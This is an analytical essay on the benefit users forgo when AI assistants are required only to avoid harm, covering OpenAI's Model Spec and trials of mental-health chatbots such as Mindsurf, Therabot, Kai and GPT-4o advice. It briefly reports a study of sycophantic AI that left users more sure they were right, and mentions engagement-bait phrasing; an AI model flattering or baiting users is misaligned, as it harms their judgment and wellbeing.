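# What users lose when AI assistants are only required to avoid harm

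## What a harm floor requires and what it leaves out

A general assistant is a chatbot for almost any task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. People ask for help with spreadsheets and cover letters, and along the way they mention debts, divorces and poor sleep. The companies that build these assistants write rules for how they should behave, and the firmest rules concern harm. For instance, an assistant must not explain how to make a weapon or encourage someone to hurt themselves. A harm floor is the general form of such a rule, under which the assistant must not leave its user worse off than some set limit but has no duty to leave the user better off.

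Any loss from a harm floor consists of help that users never received. A smoker who would have quit if someone had suggested it at the right time doesn't file a complaint when no one does. Missed chances to help therefore leave almost no trace, whereas harm produces incidents and sometimes lawsuits. Measuring the loss requires estimating both what an assistant could have done for the user and what would have happened to the user without that help.

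### One conversation under the rule

The rule is easy to write as a problem in optimisation. Let T stand for how well the assistant does the task the user set, H for the harm the conversation does to that user, and L for the most harm the developer will accept. The developer then wants an assistant that will

maximise expected T, subject to expected H ≤ L

where "expected" means averaged over all the ways the conversation might turn out. Benefit to the user counts here only so far as it is part of the task. The formula has no term for the rest of the user's life.

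Suppose a man asks for help with his CV and explains the gap in it: he and his wife divorced last spring, he took some months off, and he has been drinking more since. Now he wants to get back to work. An assistant built to the formula will do the CV well, covering the gap in one line and moving his best job to the top. It may add a kind word about the divorce, since coldness would make the help worse, but it won't bring up the drinking.

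A good careers adviser would fix the CV too, but many would then briefly return to the drinking he had mentioned. They would say that plenty of people drink more after a divorce, and that he could find out from his doctor or a short questionnaire whether it was worth worrying about. If he shrugged, the adviser would drop the subject. If they met again three weeks later, the adviser would ask how the interviews had gone, and perhaps how he was doing otherwise.

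The formula favours an assistant that doesn't mention the man's drinking. Bringing it up adds nothing to T, and may lower it if he finds the remark distracting. It also has a small chance of raising H, because he may feel judged or act on poor advice. Silence scores at least as well on both T and H. A developer who only rewards task success and penalises harm should therefore expect an assistant that stays quiet, even if nobody at the company decided that it should ignore users' drinking.

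A harm floor forbids an assistant from leaving the user worse off, but "worse off" needs a comparison. If an assistant says nothing about a man's drinking, its silence cannot harm him compared with the same evening without the chat. The silence does leave him worse off than if he had spent the hour with a good adviser, but using that comparison turns the floor into a duty to help. A harm floor is distinct from such a duty only when the developer measures harm against the user's situation without the conversation.

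### Refused, not volunteered, not followed up

Help can fail to reach a user in several ways, each with a different cause. Sometimes the assistant refuses, as when the man asks outright how to cut down safely and it replies that it cannot discuss medical matters. In this case the developer has drawn the harm limit too tightly or the model has misread it, and the remedy is to fix the limit. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, already treats many bare refusals as errors. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a flat "I can't help with that" counts as a violation.

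Sometimes the assistant does not volunteer help. The man never asks about his drinking, and the assistant says nothing about it, despite having both the cue and the relevant knowledge. In other cases, nobody follows up. The assistant mentions the doctor, the man says he will ring on Monday, and the matter ends there. Unlike a single reply, following up requires a memory of earlier conversations and some way to start a new one. Both omissions are failures of proactive help, meaning help that the user did not ask for in that conversation. A harm floor bears most directly on these two omissions because an assistant can commit both repeatedly without coming close to breaching it.

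The loss excludes any benefit that an assistant delivers on request. If the man asks how to cut down and gets a good answer, that answer was the task, so T already counts it and he has lost nothing because of the floor. A trial in which people go to a chatbot for advice and come away feeling better therefore measures what assistants can do under a floor. It is only indirect evidence about the loss, in that it suggests what the same advice might have done for people who never asked.

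A defender of the floor can reply that the man was free to ask. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to see what is right and wrong in that reply. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be. In their notation a person's "functionings" b, the things he manages to do and be, depend on his resources x, his own characteristics c and the conditions of his society s, through the pattern of use f that he chooses:

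b = f(x; s, c)

His freedom is the set of functionings he could reach by choosing differently among the resources available to him and the ways of using them. An assistant that answers any question about alcohol is one of those resources. If he knows that his drinking has become risky and prefers not to discuss it, the assistant's silence does not reduce his freedom. But London and Heidari also count information as a resource. If he has no idea that his intake has reached a level that would worry a doctor, he lacks something he would need in order to ask, and "he could have asked" is a weak defence of the assistant's silence. This defence therefore works for some users and fails for others, and an assistant reading one sentence about a divorce often can't tell which kind of user it has.

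### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published rules allow a partial check of whether any real assistant operates under a bare floor. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the outside developers who build on the model can override rules at the top level, called "root". OpenAI describes these rules as mostly prohibitive and tells the model to default to inaction when two of them conflict, so this part of the Model Spec looks like a floor.

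Other passages go further. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider how to help users with their long-term goals. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back on a request that runs against the user's best interests and then respects the user's decision. In conversations about mental health, the assistant should, when appropriate, gently encourage people to look for more support. A root rule requires it to support the user's connections to other people, even when the user has come to see it as a companion. Under the default on honesty, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a kind of lying. One could stretch that to cover the man's drinking, though the rule is aimed at deception and no one has deceived him.

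However, a group of root rules restricts the assistant to pursuing only the goals that its instructions entail. It must never steer the user toward an agenda of its own, and it must not step outside the scope of action it has agreed with the user, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. A user who has fallen out with a colleague can get advice on what to say, but the assistant may not message the colleague. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states the principle most generally, saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. This is at least a change of emphasis from the first version of the Model Spec, published in 2024, which listed "Benefit humanity" among the objectives that give a general direction to the model's behaviour.

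One of the few positive duties at root level is to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. OpenAI illustrates the threshold for speaking up with a user who is cooking on a live video call and walks away from a lit stove. The model should stay silent at that point, and OpenAI labels a warning a violation because it is premature. Once black smoke is coming off the pan, the model must speak. OpenAI handles signs of acute danger in conversation in much the same way. When a user writes that he has lost his job, cannot pay the rent and wants to know where to buy a rope, the model should address his safety and leave the shopping question unanswered. When a user who has not slept for two nights asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, it should suggest rest and a talk with someone he trusts. The man with the CV does not yet show signs of imminent harm that would require the model to speak,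 and a slow rise in drinking may never produce a sign that clear.

OpenAI has lowered the threshold for intervening with teenagers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. When credible risks arise, the model should prioritize prevention and early intervention and encourage involving parents or other trusted adults. An August 2026 update clarified how the model should relate to teens and handle false premises. OpenAI's summary of that update mentions no new duty toward adult users. So the company can write a more protective rule where it thinks one is warranted.

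OpenAI's training aims are harder to establish. Its explanation of the rule against other objectives includes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". On paper, then, its aim goes beyond avoiding harm. But the company calls the Model Spec an interface, not an account of its training methods. It has released a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of representative scenarios to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI had earlier begun to collect difficult prompts for the same purpose. Compliance has risen from one model to the next, with the minor caveat that OpenAI scored older models against newer rules. OpenAI also concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, because training lags behind the text, models sometimes learn the wrong thing from it, and it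 cannot cover every situation.

Tests like these can establish whether a reply matches the rules, but not whether the man who received it drank less in the following months. Some of the training described in OpenAI's notes does go beyond prohibition. In October 2025, with guidance from mental health experts, the company updated a version of GPT-5 to recognise distress better and point people to crisis resources, though this again addresses acute cases. Describing OpenAI's policy as a bare harm floor is therefore a simplification, but not a large one. The document combines hard limits on harm with gentler encouragement to care about the user, and it sets a high threshold for interrupting adults.

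### Why a developer would prefer a floor

There is a reasonable case for requiring only that assistants avoid harm. Harm is easier to specify than helpfulness, at least at the extremes. Two people who read the same answer about explosives will usually agree on whether it crossed a line, but they may disagree about whether a remark on someone's drinking was helpful. OpenAI notes that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and on values that people do not share. It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. The assistant also rarely knows the user's full situation. A user who says he is "drinking more" may already be seeing a counsellor, or may mean a second beer on Fridays.

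Companies also have to consider liability. The social scientist Ben Tappin's essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, from around mid-2026, describes Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to bring about a decision the person would not otherwise have made, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, and a company can be in breach without intent. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case when he wrote. Even so, a company's lawyers will see that an assistant that talks a user into something, and does it badly, might fall under the article, while one that fixes the CV and says nothing else will not.

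Much proactive help is persuasive technology, meaning interactive systems designed to change what people do or believe without force or deception. An app that helps people stop smoking is also persuasive technology, but its users downloaded it for that purpose. A general assistant that brings up alcohol during a conversation about a CV is trying to influence someone who did not sign up for it. Unrequested offers can also become bait. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of its models to reduce teaser-style phrasing such as "You'll never believe…". A check-in from an assistant three weeks after a conversation might be meant kindly or meant to raise engagement (how much people use a product), and the two can look the same from the outside.

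These reasons justify caution about what an assistant does unasked, but they are weaker grounds for giving it no positive aim at all. OpenAI's document shows that a company can write usable guidance on matters of judgment, such as when to push back, by giving worked examples. London and Heidari think it should be axiomatic that an ethical AI system produces some benefit, because otherwise nothing would justify its expense or the harms its makers cannot entirely remove. They find it surprising that roughly half of the frameworks for ethical AI do not mention beneficence, the duty to do good. That count comes from a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues, published before ChatGPT existed, so it reflects the field's habits more than any company's current rules.

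In London and Heidari's account, everyone has a claim to a basic minimum, and real assistance goes further by helping people advance their own plans. But they list unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination as ways an interaction can go wrong, and they warn that well-meaning people can commit some of these wrongs when trying to help. On that view, a remark about drinking is assistance if it serves something the man himself cares about, such as holding down the next job, but is hard to distinguish from nagging if it serves only the developer's idea of a healthy life.

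### Compared with what

Any claim about what users lose depends on what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. Tappin builds his whole essay on this point. He acknowledges that it is not new but thinks people still lose sight of it when they read research on chatbots. He argues that the effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened otherwise, rather than a fixed property of the chatbot. Changing the alternative can therefore change the size of the effect and even its sign.

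His opening example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In a study published in *Science*, people who discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were afterwards more convinced that they were right, and less inclined to apologise, than people who discussed one with a non-sycophantic AI. But in one experiment the researchers had told the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without a chatbot, most people would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who would rarely be that critical and might flatter them as much as the sycophantic AI did, or more.

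Research on loneliness also shows that a chatbot's benefit depends on what it is compared with. In an experiment Tappin describes, people were randomly assigned to spend 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by roughly the same amount in the first two groups, while the other two reported no such fall. The chatbot therefore helped people who would otherwise have watched videos, but made little or no difference to people who would otherwise have talked to a stranger. Tappin criticises the study's design and analysis, and notes that nobody compared the chatbot with an evening among friends, which might have made the chatbot look harmful.

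He thinks no comparison is right for every purpose, but that research on how chatbots affect people and society should compare using them with what people would have done instead. Very little evidence exists on what that is. He suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a product for a while. Diaries won't solve the further problem that the alternatives change as more people adopt chatbots. For example, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

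In a trial, the control group serves as the counterfactual. A waitlist control group gets nothing until the trial ends, then gets the treatment. An active control group does some other activity of similar length, such as keeping a journal. In a trial published in 2025, people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders spent four weeks using Therabot, a chatbot that experts tuned for mental health treatment. Their symptoms improved significantly compared with those of a waitlist group. Critics objected to the comparison. One reason, Tappin reports, is that being on a waitlist may itself make symptoms worse, because it is stressful to know that help exists but not be able to have it yet. If so, part of the apparent benefit could come from the control group getting worse. But therapists are scarce, so for some people the alternative is months of waiting.

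A user under a harm floor still has an assistant that answers whatever he asks, so the relevant comparison for proactive help is with an otherwise identical assistant that also volunteers help and follows up. Neither kind of control group quite matches this. A trial that compares a coaching app with a waitlist measures what the app does for people who would otherwise have had nothing, so it will tend to overstate the benefit users lose under a harm floor.

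### Forgone benefit as a quantity

Trials measure wellbeing on many different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. They take the difference between the average scores of the treated and control groups and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and the treated group ends up 2 points ahead, the effect is 0.2 SD. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average treated person ahead of about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At 0.5 SD the figure is about 69%, and at 0.8 SD about 79%. The questionnaire is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how the person's life is going.

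Forgone benefit is the wellbeing that users would have gained from help an assistant could have given and did not, compared with what happened instead. As a sum it looks like this:

forgone benefit = people reached × uptake × effect against the counterfactual × duration − harms

People reached are the users the assistant could have offered help to because it had some cue that they needed it. Uptake is the share of them who would have acted on the offer. The effect is the average gain for those who acted, beyond what they would have got from a friend, a doctor or their own second thoughts. Duration is how long the gain lasts, and a four-week trial gives little evidence about what happens after week four. Harms cover everything the offer does to people who did not need it or did not want it.

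An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose an assistant could raise the subject of alcohol with a million users who have mentioned drinking more. One in twenty acts on it, and their wellbeing improves by an average of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for half a year. The total gain is 5,000 SD-years, where one SD-year is a gain of one standard deviation that lasts a year. If half of that gain would have happened anyway, because a sister or a doctor would have raised the subject, the assistant adds 2,500 SD-years.

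The harms can be just as large and go unnoticed. The remark reaches all million users, including the 950,000 who do nothing about it. If embarrassment or irritation lowers average wellbeing across all of them by a quarter of a standard deviation for one week, the loss is about 4,800 SD-years, which nearly cancels even the larger figure. A drop of that size is probably far too much to expect from one tactful sentence, but it might not be for a clumsy one or a weekly reminder.

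Two cautions apply when real trial results go into the formula. First, many trials report the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including people who never opened the app. That figure already accounts for uptake, so multiplying by uptake again would make the estimate too low. Second, most of the evidence on digital coaching comes from apps designed and tested for one health or behaviour goal, which their users chose before they started. The man with the CV came for help with his CV, so he may well be less likely to act on advice about alcohol, and benefit less from it, than someone who went looking for help with drinking.

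## The Mindsurf trial of AI coaching for women in distress

In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) report on a trial of an AI coaching app called Mindsurf. They offered free access to half of 1,964 Mexican women in psychological distress, made the other half wait, and followed both groups for six months. The trial was much larger and longer than most; those in an earlier review of such tools had a median of 148 participants and a median length of four weeks. The offer of Mindsurf improved the women's mental health by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained at six months, when few of them still used the app.

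Mindsurf is a purpose-built app that people choose because they want help with their mental health, so we can learn from the trial what coaching does for people who are open to it. It is harder to tell whether a general assistant could do as much for a man who wants help with his CV. That depends on what the app does, who the women were and what the researchers compared the app with.

### The app and its safeguards

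Mindsurf draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment in which people learn to change unhelpful thoughts and do more of what lifts their mood. It has a mood diary, self-assessment questionnaires, a library of audio and guided exercises, and an AI agent that users can talk to freely. The agent also directs users to exercises that suit what they have told it. In one screenshot, it opens the conversation by mentioning the feelings the user has just logged in her diary and asking what caused them. An agent required only to avoid harm wouldn't have to ask this, although a woman who opens a wellbeing app has more or less invited the question.

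The company restricts the agent to mental health and closely related topics. When asked for a recipe, it declined and briefly described the principles of healthy eating instead. Its answers draw only on vetted material such as CBT manuals. If a user writes about harming herself, the agent urges her to call an emergency number, a helpline or the emergency contact she named at registration, depending on how serious the danger seems. A separate AI system flags alarming messages for people to review, and mental health professionals read a sample of anonymised conversations.

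### Who took part

The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2025. Their advertisements asked women in Mexico whether they were interested in their emotional wellbeing, without mentioning treatment or an app. About 826,000 people saw the advertisements, about 31,000 clicked on them, and 6,690 completed a screening survey. Participants had to be women aged 18 to 50 with no graduate education and a household income below about $1,435 a month. They also had to score at least 3 out of 12 on a short screen for depression and anxiety, which indicates at least mild distress.

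Of the 2,923 women who qualified, 2,184 completed a longer survey and 1,964 then signed a pledge to take part, which was meant to discourage dropping out. Their average age was 38. About half had jobs, and 31% had seen a therapist in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned 983 to get the app immediately and 981 to get it after six months.

Both groups answered surveys after one, two and six months. The main outcome was an index that combined four standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing. The women also answered questions about sleep, work and daily habits, and replied to a weekly WhatsApp message by choosing a happy, neutral or sad emoji. At six months, 82% of the women completed the survey, and the rate was almost the same in both groups. The researchers could see how long each woman used the app, but not what she said to the agent.

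### What changed

The table averages results over the three surveys. It compares all the women offered the app with all those who had to wait for it, so the treatment group includes the 13% who never downloaded it.

| Outcome | Women waiting | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse depression | 62% | 12 points lower |
| Moderate or worse anxiety | 43% | 9 points lower |
| Severe depression | 10% | 2.7 points lower |
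| Severe anxiety | 16% | 2.3 points lower |
| Wellbeing score (0 to 100) | 35.6 | 5.3 higher |
| Sleep per night | 7.05 hours | 10 minutes more |
| Days of work missed per week | 0.49 | 0.08 fewer |

An effect of 0.29 SD puts the average woman with the app ahead of about 61% of those without it. The effect was 0.31 SD at one month and 0.25 SD at six, a decline small enough that it could be due to chance. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, the app lowered the average score by 1.6 points. Moderate depression starts at 10, and the women waiting for the app averaged 11.8, so a small shift moved many women below that threshold.

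The fall in severe cases is some reassurance about safety, because severe symptoms might have become more common if the agent had helped most women while badly upsetting a few. That comparison would still miss harm to a handful of women, and the researchers had no transcripts to check.

Women who started with moderate distress improved the most, by 0.42 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for those with mild distress and 0.28 SD for those with severe distress. Angelucci and colleagues had also asked experts to forecast the results, and the median expert predicted an improvement of 0.13 SD after three weeks, less than half of what the researchers found at one month. That gap could mean that experts underrate these apps, or it could be a reason to wait for someone to repeat the trial.

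### Longer access, no further gain

Use of the app fell quickly, from 82% of the treatment group in the first week to 36% in week 8 and 10% in week 26. Many companies and donors would conclude that the product was failing. The researchers ran a second experiment to find out whether the women who stopped using the app were missing anything.

Everyone in the treatment group had the full app for three months. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to keep full access for another three months, while the other half kept only the mood diary. By six months, the women with extended access had used the app for an average of 242 minutes in total, compared with 174 minutes for the rest, so longer access raised use by 39%.

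Extended access had not improved the women's mental health any further. Compared with the women still waiting, those with extended access were 0.23 SD better off, and those who had lost access were 0.26 SD better off. The 0.03 SD difference slightly favors shorter access, but is well within what chance would produce.

The margin of error around the difference runs from about −0.16 to +0.10 SD. If benefit rose in proportion to time spent, and 174 minutes produced 0.26 SD, then another 68 minutes should have added about 0.10 SD, which is at the edge of that range. The experiment is therefore evidence against each extra hour helping as much as the last, though it can't exclude a small extra gain. It also covers only months four to six. Nobody randomised women to either one week or three months of access, so the shortest useful course is unknown.

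Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned skills early and kept using them. At six months, those offered the app were doing breathing exercises and following a sleep routine on more days of the week than those still waiting for it. They also wrote about their feelings more often, but that difference fell from 0.84 days a week at two months to 0.26 at six. The researchers estimate that better sleep and healthier habits account for 34% to 48% of the mental health gain. I would treat that share as a rough guide, since people who feel better also sleep better, and one question about sleep counts towards both the sleep measure and the depression score.

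### Engagement and benefit come apart

Companies track engagement because it is easy to measure and available the same day, but in this trial it would have been a poor guide to the app's benefits. Nine in ten women had stopped using the app by six months, yet their group was still 0.25 SD better off. Extending access raised use by 39% but had no measurable effect on mental health. The heaviest users did not gain noticeably more either. A woman who spent 151 minutes on the app in the first month benefited by an estimated 0.01 SD more than one who spent only 20.

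They suggest asking people how they are by text message instead. The weekly emoji shows how little this can require, and it followed the same general pattern as the surveys. But it is a rough proxy. Among women without the app, the correlation between happy emojis and the wellbeing questionnaire was only 0.26 at one month and 0.38 at six, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Mindsurf mostly sells subscriptions to institutions, at roughly $1 per user per month. A company that sold a similar app to individuals would lose revenue when a customer learned what she needed in six weeks and cancelled, even though the app had improved her health. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that private sellers may capture only a fraction of the value they create, so the market supplies too little of this kind of help. A seller might also find it more profitable to make its coach hard to leave than to make it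 teach quickly.

Companies whose general assistants are funded by monthly subscriptions or advertising face the same temptation. OpenAI's commitment to optimise for user benefit has a practical effect only if the company measures benefit separately from time spent.

### More therapy, not less

The offer of the app made women in this trial more likely to see a therapist, although critics of mental health apps worry that people will use them in place of one. About 15% of the waiting group had seen a therapist in the previous month, and the offer raised that share by 5 percentage points, or about a third. The difference grew from 3 points at one month to 8 at six months. It came almost entirely from women whose distress was moderate or severe at the start, who presumably needed therapy most.

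Referral inside the app can't explain the increase, because only four women contacted a therapist that way. Angelucci and colleagues offer two explanations. Coaching may make therapy work better, for instance because a woman who sleeps properly can concentrate in a session. Or it may make therapy easier to reach, since finding a therapist, booking and turning up are all harder for someone who is very depressed. The data don't show which matters more.

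The researchers estimate that the extra therapy accounts for at most 5% of the improvement in mental health. But if coaching helps people get to a professional, an assistant that never offers coaching may also leave some users without care they would otherwise have found.

### What the benefits are worth

Angelucci and colleagues put the cost of the app at $6 per woman for six months and compare that with two kinds of benefit. The simpler calculation uses only missed work:

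0.078 fewer missed days a week × 26 weeks ≈ 2 days

2 days × $17.23, Mexico's daily minimum wage ≈ $35

$35 ÷ $6 ≈ 6

The larger figure adds the value of better health, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of a full year of healthy life. A condition that falls short of that gets a weight between 0 and 1, and moderate depression has a weight of 0.396:

12% of women × half a year = 0.06 years of depression avoided

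0.06 × 0.396 ≈ 0.024 DALYs

0.024 × $100,000 ≈ $2,400

$2,400 ÷ $6 ≈ 400

The missed-work ratio is the more solid of the two, but the margin of error on missed days is so wide that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. The 400-fold figure depends mostly on valuing each DALY at $100,000, which comes from a framework by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. At $10,000 per DALY, the ratio would be about 40. The calculation also treats every woman who drops below the threshold for moderate depression as if she had no depression left, but roughly half of the reduction in moderate or worse cases was a shift to mild depression.

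The cost could also be higher than $6, which is a price per user at scale and leaves out the expense of finding people who want the app. When Angelucci and colleagues add the cost of the extra therapy, which they assume is $100 a month, the cost per woman rises to about $37 and the combined ratio falls to 65. The app looks like good value under any of these assumptions, mainly because $6 is so little money, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

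### Reasons for caution

The trial's biggest weakness is that its control group got nothing for six months. As in Therabot's trial, the wait itself may have made people feel worse. Women in the treatment group may also have felt better because they were pleased to get something. They were already 10 percentage points more likely to send a happy emoji in the first week, which may be early for new habits to have had much effect. An active control group, perhaps with an app of articles about sleep and stress, would have helped to separate the effect of coaching from the effects of attention and hope.

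Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported, and the women knew which group they were in. Angelucci and colleagues tested whether this biased the answers. At the end of the final survey, they told a random fifth of respondents that the researchers expected the app to improve wellbeing, then asked everyone some of the questions again. If women with the app had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, being told this should have made them report better health. It didn't, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a shift almost as large as the app's whole effect on that questionnaire. More convincingly, women who tended to give socially approved answers at the outset did not report larger gains.

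The women also completed two timed tasks, which did not rely on self-report. In one they counted zeros in a grid, and in the other they named the colour of words, some of them upsetting. The researchers cite faster reactions in the colour task as evidence that the benefits are real, but the reactions were faster only at one month, and the combined score for both tasks showed no clear effect over the whole period. People can feel much better without getting faster at such tasks, so this doesn't refute the main result, but the objective measures add little support for it.

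The women who took part had clicked on an advertisement about emotional wellbeing, completed several surveys and promised to stay in the trial. The promise made the data more complete, but it also favoured women who follow through on things. The researchers had first planned a larger trial of 4,000 women on low incomes, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists register their trials. The smaller sample makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

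I think the app probably helped. The gains lasted for months and appeared across many outcomes, and disappointment among the women waiting is unlikely to have produced all of them. But 0.29 SD is the benefit compared with nothing, and the benefit over a reasonable alternative is likely to be smaller.

### Therabot and a trial against group therapy

The trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, produced more striking figures. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, symptoms fell by 51% among users with depression, 31% among those with generalised anxiety and 19% among those with eating disorders. These percentages compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. In the Mindsurf trial, for example, the average depression score of the women on the waiting list fell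 from 12.3 at one month to 11.2 at six months.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson, one of the researchers, likens the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so the comparison is with other studies of different patients. Users spent an average of six hours with Therabot, about as long as eight therapy sessions, and clinicians monitored its replies. The trial adds to the evidence that a carefully built chatbot helps more than waiting for treatment, but it does not show how one would compare with a human therapist.

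Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared Kai, an AI platform that works through ordinary messaging apps, with face-to-face group therapy and a waitlist. The trial involved 995 Israeli university students with mild to moderate distress (PsyPost, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*), 336 of whom used Kai for 12 weeks. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waitlist (ConsultantLive, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*).

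Those two numbers are almost the same, so group therapy did no better than waiting. A later paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed scores and reports nearly identical results for 977 students, apparently from the same trial. On a scale from 0 to 21, average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai users and rose from 7.5 to about 8.7 in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other students getting worse.

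The trial may have run through a stressful part of the academic year, in which case keeping anxiety from rising is a real benefit. But group therapy left people as anxious as no therapy did, so it was a weak comparison for anxiety. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's lead over it on that measure was too small to pass the researchers' stricter test of significance. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the product, and that is a reason to want an independent trial.

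Shoshani and colleagues also found that lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and that this heavier use statistically accounted for their larger fall in anxiety. This seems to conflict with the Mindsurf results, but nobody randomly assigned students to use Kai more or less. People who find an app helpful tend to keep opening it, so use and improvement can rise together even if extra use does nothing. I trust the Mindsurf experiment more on this point because its researchers controlled who had longer access.

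### What carries over to a general assistant

The trial's most encouraging lesson is that help can be brief. Three to four hours of coaching, spread over months, was associated with gains that lasted after it ended. An assistant could help the man with the CV set up a few habits and then leave him alone, without becoming his companion or messaging him every day. People also seem to want this kind of help at night, when general assistants are available. In the trial, 37% of Mindsurf sessions began between nine in the evening and six in the morning.

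The size of the effect carries over much less well to general assistants. In the trial, 87% of the women offered the app downloaded it, and the estimated gain for those who did was about 0.33 SD. If only one in twenty users took up a general assistant's offer and benefited as much, the average gain across everyone who received the offer would be under 0.02 SD, even before allowing for the tendency of effects to shrink at scale. The trial also excluded women who weren't in distress, and those with mild distress gained half as much as those with moderate distress. With a general assistant, it would often be unclear whether a user was in distress, or how severely.

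The comparison also changes, because the man with the CV already has an assistant he can ask. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison we need. They assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But this was a pilot with around 60 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, much larger than any we would expect between two chatbots.

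These trials are most relevant to users who accept an explicit offer. Suppose the assistant finishes the CV and asks the man whether he would like a short course on drinking less, and he says yes. He is then in a similar position to a woman who has just downloaded Mindsurf, provided that the course is as structured as Mindsurf's and has comparable safeguards. A passing remark about his drinking would be much weaker help, and a single conversation full of good advice may be too. In a UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, a general assistant, researchers found no comparable gain in wellbeing.

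## The UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys and usage data suggest up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Most of them probably ask a general assistant, not a coaching app. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The team gave 2,302 British adults one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, but their wellbeing was no higher than that of people who had chatted with it about a hobby.

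Everyone in the advice groups had agreed to talk about a problem, so the trial doesn't directly measure what users lose when an assistant stays silent. It does give a rough idea of how much a general assistant's advice helps someone willing to hear it. The trial also includes an experiment with safety instructions, which comes closer to measuring what users lose when an assistant is only required to avoid harm.

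### Eight prompts and a chat about hobbies

The researchers recruited participants in July 2025 through Prolific, an online research panel, and the sample broadly matched the UK census. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The health questions included whether they drank more alcohol than they would like, and the career questions included whether they were unemployed. Someone with both problems would have been asked about only one of them.

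The researchers then randomly assigned people to nine groups of about 256. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem under different system prompts, which are instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. The prompts varied in three ways:

- **Safety.** The minimal prompt described the model as an expert in therapy and medicine and told it to keep the user safe. The safety-oriented prompt added a long list of duties, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring the user to an expert when necessary.
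- **Actionability.** One version told the model to behave like a good friend and allowed any kind of advice. The other told it to behave like a skilled counsellor or doctor and suggest specific steps, such as building a habit.
- **Personal information.** Half of the prompts included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The trial varied three factors with two settings each, which made eight combinations. This design is efficient because every comparison uses all eight groups. For example, the researchers could estimate the effect of the safety prompt by comparing about 1,000 people who had it with about 1,000 who didn't.

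The ninth group was the control. Its members talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest, without any special instructions on safety or advice.

Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up, which 95% completed. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, sleep, social life and work, into a single wellbeing score.

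### Who followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. In the hobby group, whose chatbot made suggestions in roughly four of every ten replies, 59.5% said they had followed its suggestions. Giving the model personal information raised the share in the advice groups from 73.6% to 77.7%, but neither the safety prompt nor the request for concrete steps made a clear difference.

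People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a reason for developers to build in safeguards instead of relying on users' discretion.

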